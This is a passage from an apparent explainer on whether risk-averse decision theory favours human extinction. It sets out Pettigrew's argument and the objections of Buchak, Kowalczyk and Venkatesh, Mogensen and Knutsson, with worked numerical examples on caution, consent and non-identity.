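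The model's result depends just as much on that mediocre future being worth almost nothing compared with the long happy one. It has a probability of about 99 per cent but only a hundred-millionth of the value. If it were worth ten times as much, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice at an exponent of 1.5, and if it were worth 100 times as much, no reasonable degree of caution would favour extinction.

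In 2022 Pettigrew was agnostic about whether to blame the theory of value, the decision theory or something else for this result. In the version published in *The Monist* in 2024, he presents the result as a challenge to longtermism, "not as an argument for hastening extinction".

A critic on the forum thought it challenged Buchak's theory instead. Most people would consider it insane to destroy the world to avoid a one in 10 million risk of a terrible future when a wonderful one is much more likely. If the main reason to accept the theory is that it matches ordinary caution, this is a serious failure. Pettigrew answered that expected value also leads to strange choices, such as raising the chance of a billion-year future by one in 10^14 instead of saving a million lives today. That is a fair reply to someone who defends expected value by intuition, but as the critic pointed out, many of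 its defenders have other arguments for it.

### Whose caution should count?

So far the result applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew argues that it should apply to other donors too, because their choices affect cautious people. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous slope. The leader can't consult the others, and if she falls they will all be badly hurt. All eight agree on the odds and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but three are too cautious to go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though the other five would continue.

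Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strict, since it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one in a million chance that the person would object. He prefers to combine the attitudes of everyone affected, give the cautious ones extra weight, and apply the rule only when somebody might be harmed. Most people are cautious and future people probably will be too, so he expects the combined attitude to favour extinction.

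Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we have much reason to defer to other people's attitudes in this way. If someone's caution is only her judgement about how to pursue her goals, we can't infer from it what is good for her. They think a more natural explanation of the climbing case is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is.

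Another difficulty is that our choices affect future people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. Caution favours waiting and love of risk favours not waiting, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have chosen differently.

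The parent could judge each option by the attitude to risk of the child it would produce, but this can favour a worse environment. Suppose her child has an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life in either place. Both possible lives would be slightly better in the suburbs, but a child raised there would be cautious, while one raised in the city would love risk. The city child would rate their gamble more highly than the suburban child would rate theirs, so by this method the parent should move to the city, even though the odds are the same and both possible lives are slightly worse there.

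Pettigrew suggests avoiding a risk if every population that might exist would be cautious enough to reject it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that condition is unlikely to hold.

Mogensen argues that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk even when it is certain who will exist. Suppose two people each have 5 units of welfare, and we can toss a coin that gives 11 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both have the risk function p², so each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But total welfare is 10 without the toss and 11 with it, however the coin lands. Pettigrew combines the two people's attitudes and then applies the result to total welfare, so his method implies that we should toss the coin even though both people would rather we didn't.

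Pettigrew defends such verdicts by pointing out that any plausible theory that aims at the greatest total must prefer an option that is certain to produce more. Mogensen agrees about what follows for a utilitarian, but objects that nobody can justify this method as a way of respecting the two people's caution.

To respect it, we would have to work out how good the gamble is for each person by her own attitude, and then add up the results. That fails when people's existence is uncertain, because someone who never exists has no level of welfare to put into the calculation. We could instead work out how good the gamble is for each person given that a particular population exists, and then weight the possible populations by their probabilities. But Mogensen shows, with an example from Tim L. Williamson, that this method can count an extra good life against an option.

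Three states are equally likely, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10 and a different set of people in each. With p², this gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. If we add one person with a modestly good life to the third state, the second and third states contain the same three people. Given that those three exist, two of them face an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 2.5 to each. The newcomer faces an even chance of 1 or nothing, worth 0.25. The second and third states together then count as 5.25, and the gamble's value falls to about 4.56, although nobody is worse off.

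Mogensen knows of no principle that avoids such results and still respects people's attitudes to risk. He could imagine respecting only the attitudes of people certain to exist, but those attitudes would then have little bearing on the far future. These objections don't affect Hannah, who is cautious because of her own attitude to risk.

### Is extinction the cautious choice?

Even if Hannah gives the worst outcomes extra weight, she may have a better option than bringing about extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recommend working directly against what could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. In Hannah's example with p², moving one percentage point of probability from vast suffering to extinction was worth 0.0181, while moving it to utopia is worth 0.0282. Whatever someone's attitude to risk, the same reduction in the risk of misery is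 worth more if it leads to a better future than if it leads to extinction.

Extinction could still be the better option if it were a much easier way to reduce that risk. But the Quiet End Foundation's peaceful methods are unlikely to work, since a voluntary end to humanity would require everyone to stop having children. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think realistic attempts would involve things like engineered diseases, great-power war or reckless development of AI, and these could make life miserable for the survivors. An attempt at extinction could therefore make the outcome Hannah most wants to avoid more likely.

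They also describe a case in which risk-weighting has strange implications for whether to wait. Suppose all civilisations have a 30 per cent chance of becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70 per cent chance of becoming utopias, worth 100 each. With p², one such civilisation is worth −2, so Hannah would rather its planet were empty. If humanity dies out now, only a civilisation on a neighbouring planet remains, and the value is −2. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of being able to reach that planet and prevent the civilisation there before dying out itself.

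Waiting might therefore prevent a gamble that Hannah considers bad, yet the theory values waiting at −15.5. The chance of leaving both planets empty reduces the weight on the worst outcome from 0.51 to about 0.28, but it reduces the weight on the best outcome by more, from 0.49 to about 0.12. In Hannah's first example, the same effect made the mixture of survival and extinction worse than either alone. Clara would wait, other things being equal, because preventing a possible dystopia elsewhere reduces expected suffering.

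### Risks that nobody agreed to

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use consent only to explain the climbing case, and don't claim that there is a duty to avoid significant risks of harm without consent. Knutsson relies on consent more directly in his 2025 paper in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. He thinks it especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering when she hasn't agreed to it and only other people stand to gain, and worse still if they stand to gain only what he calls a pure benefit.

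Knutsson compares two drivers. One speeds an injured stranger to hospital to save her from a life of chronic pain, which slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. The other drives in the same way just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks the first driver may well be doing the right thing, but the second is not.

Settling space to create happy lives looks more like the second case. A utopia and a future of vast suffering would have such different histories that they would contain different people, so the victims of a bad future would never have had a chance of living in the utopia. Hannah's formula weighs a 50 per cent chance of utopia against a 10 per cent chance of torture as if both were one person's prospects. Knutsson denies that a larger benefit to others is enough to justify the risk.

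This objection is about what people may do, and it doesn't change the value of any outcome. Suppose a distant civilisation that nobody here can influence faces the same odds as Hannah's. Someone who accepts Knutsson's argument could still give that civilisation's future an expected value of 0.4 and hope it survives, while thinking it wrong to start such a civilisation herself. Knutsson does doubt that anything has positive value, but his argument about consent doesn't depend on that doubt, so it can't supply an exchange rate for Emma or a risk function for Hannah.

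The argument does support giving up some of civilisation's potential. Suppose settlers could fill one more star system, with a one in 1,000 chance that its ten billion inhabitants would live in constant torment. If that torment would be as bad as a happy system is good, the settlement's expected value is 99.8 per cent of a happy system's. On Knutsson's view, the inhabitants' lack of consent counts heavily against settling, and nobody suffers if the system stays empty.

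Knutsson describes a hurdle that the reasons for imposing a risk of extreme suffering must clear, but he gives no figure for it, so it is unclear how strong those reasons must be. He doesn't claim that such a risk is never acceptable for a pure benefit. If that were true, the smallest chance of torture would rule out the settlement, and Huemer's objection to lexical views would apply again.

The hurdle also applies to forced extinction, which would kill billions of people without their consent. Knutsson would treat it much like any other mass death. He allows that failing to create someone may not count as imposing a risk, which makes voluntary extinction easier to defend than forced extinction. But he also thinks people may try to prevent extinction, generally by means that don't make severe, large-scale suffering more likely, such as preventing great wars.
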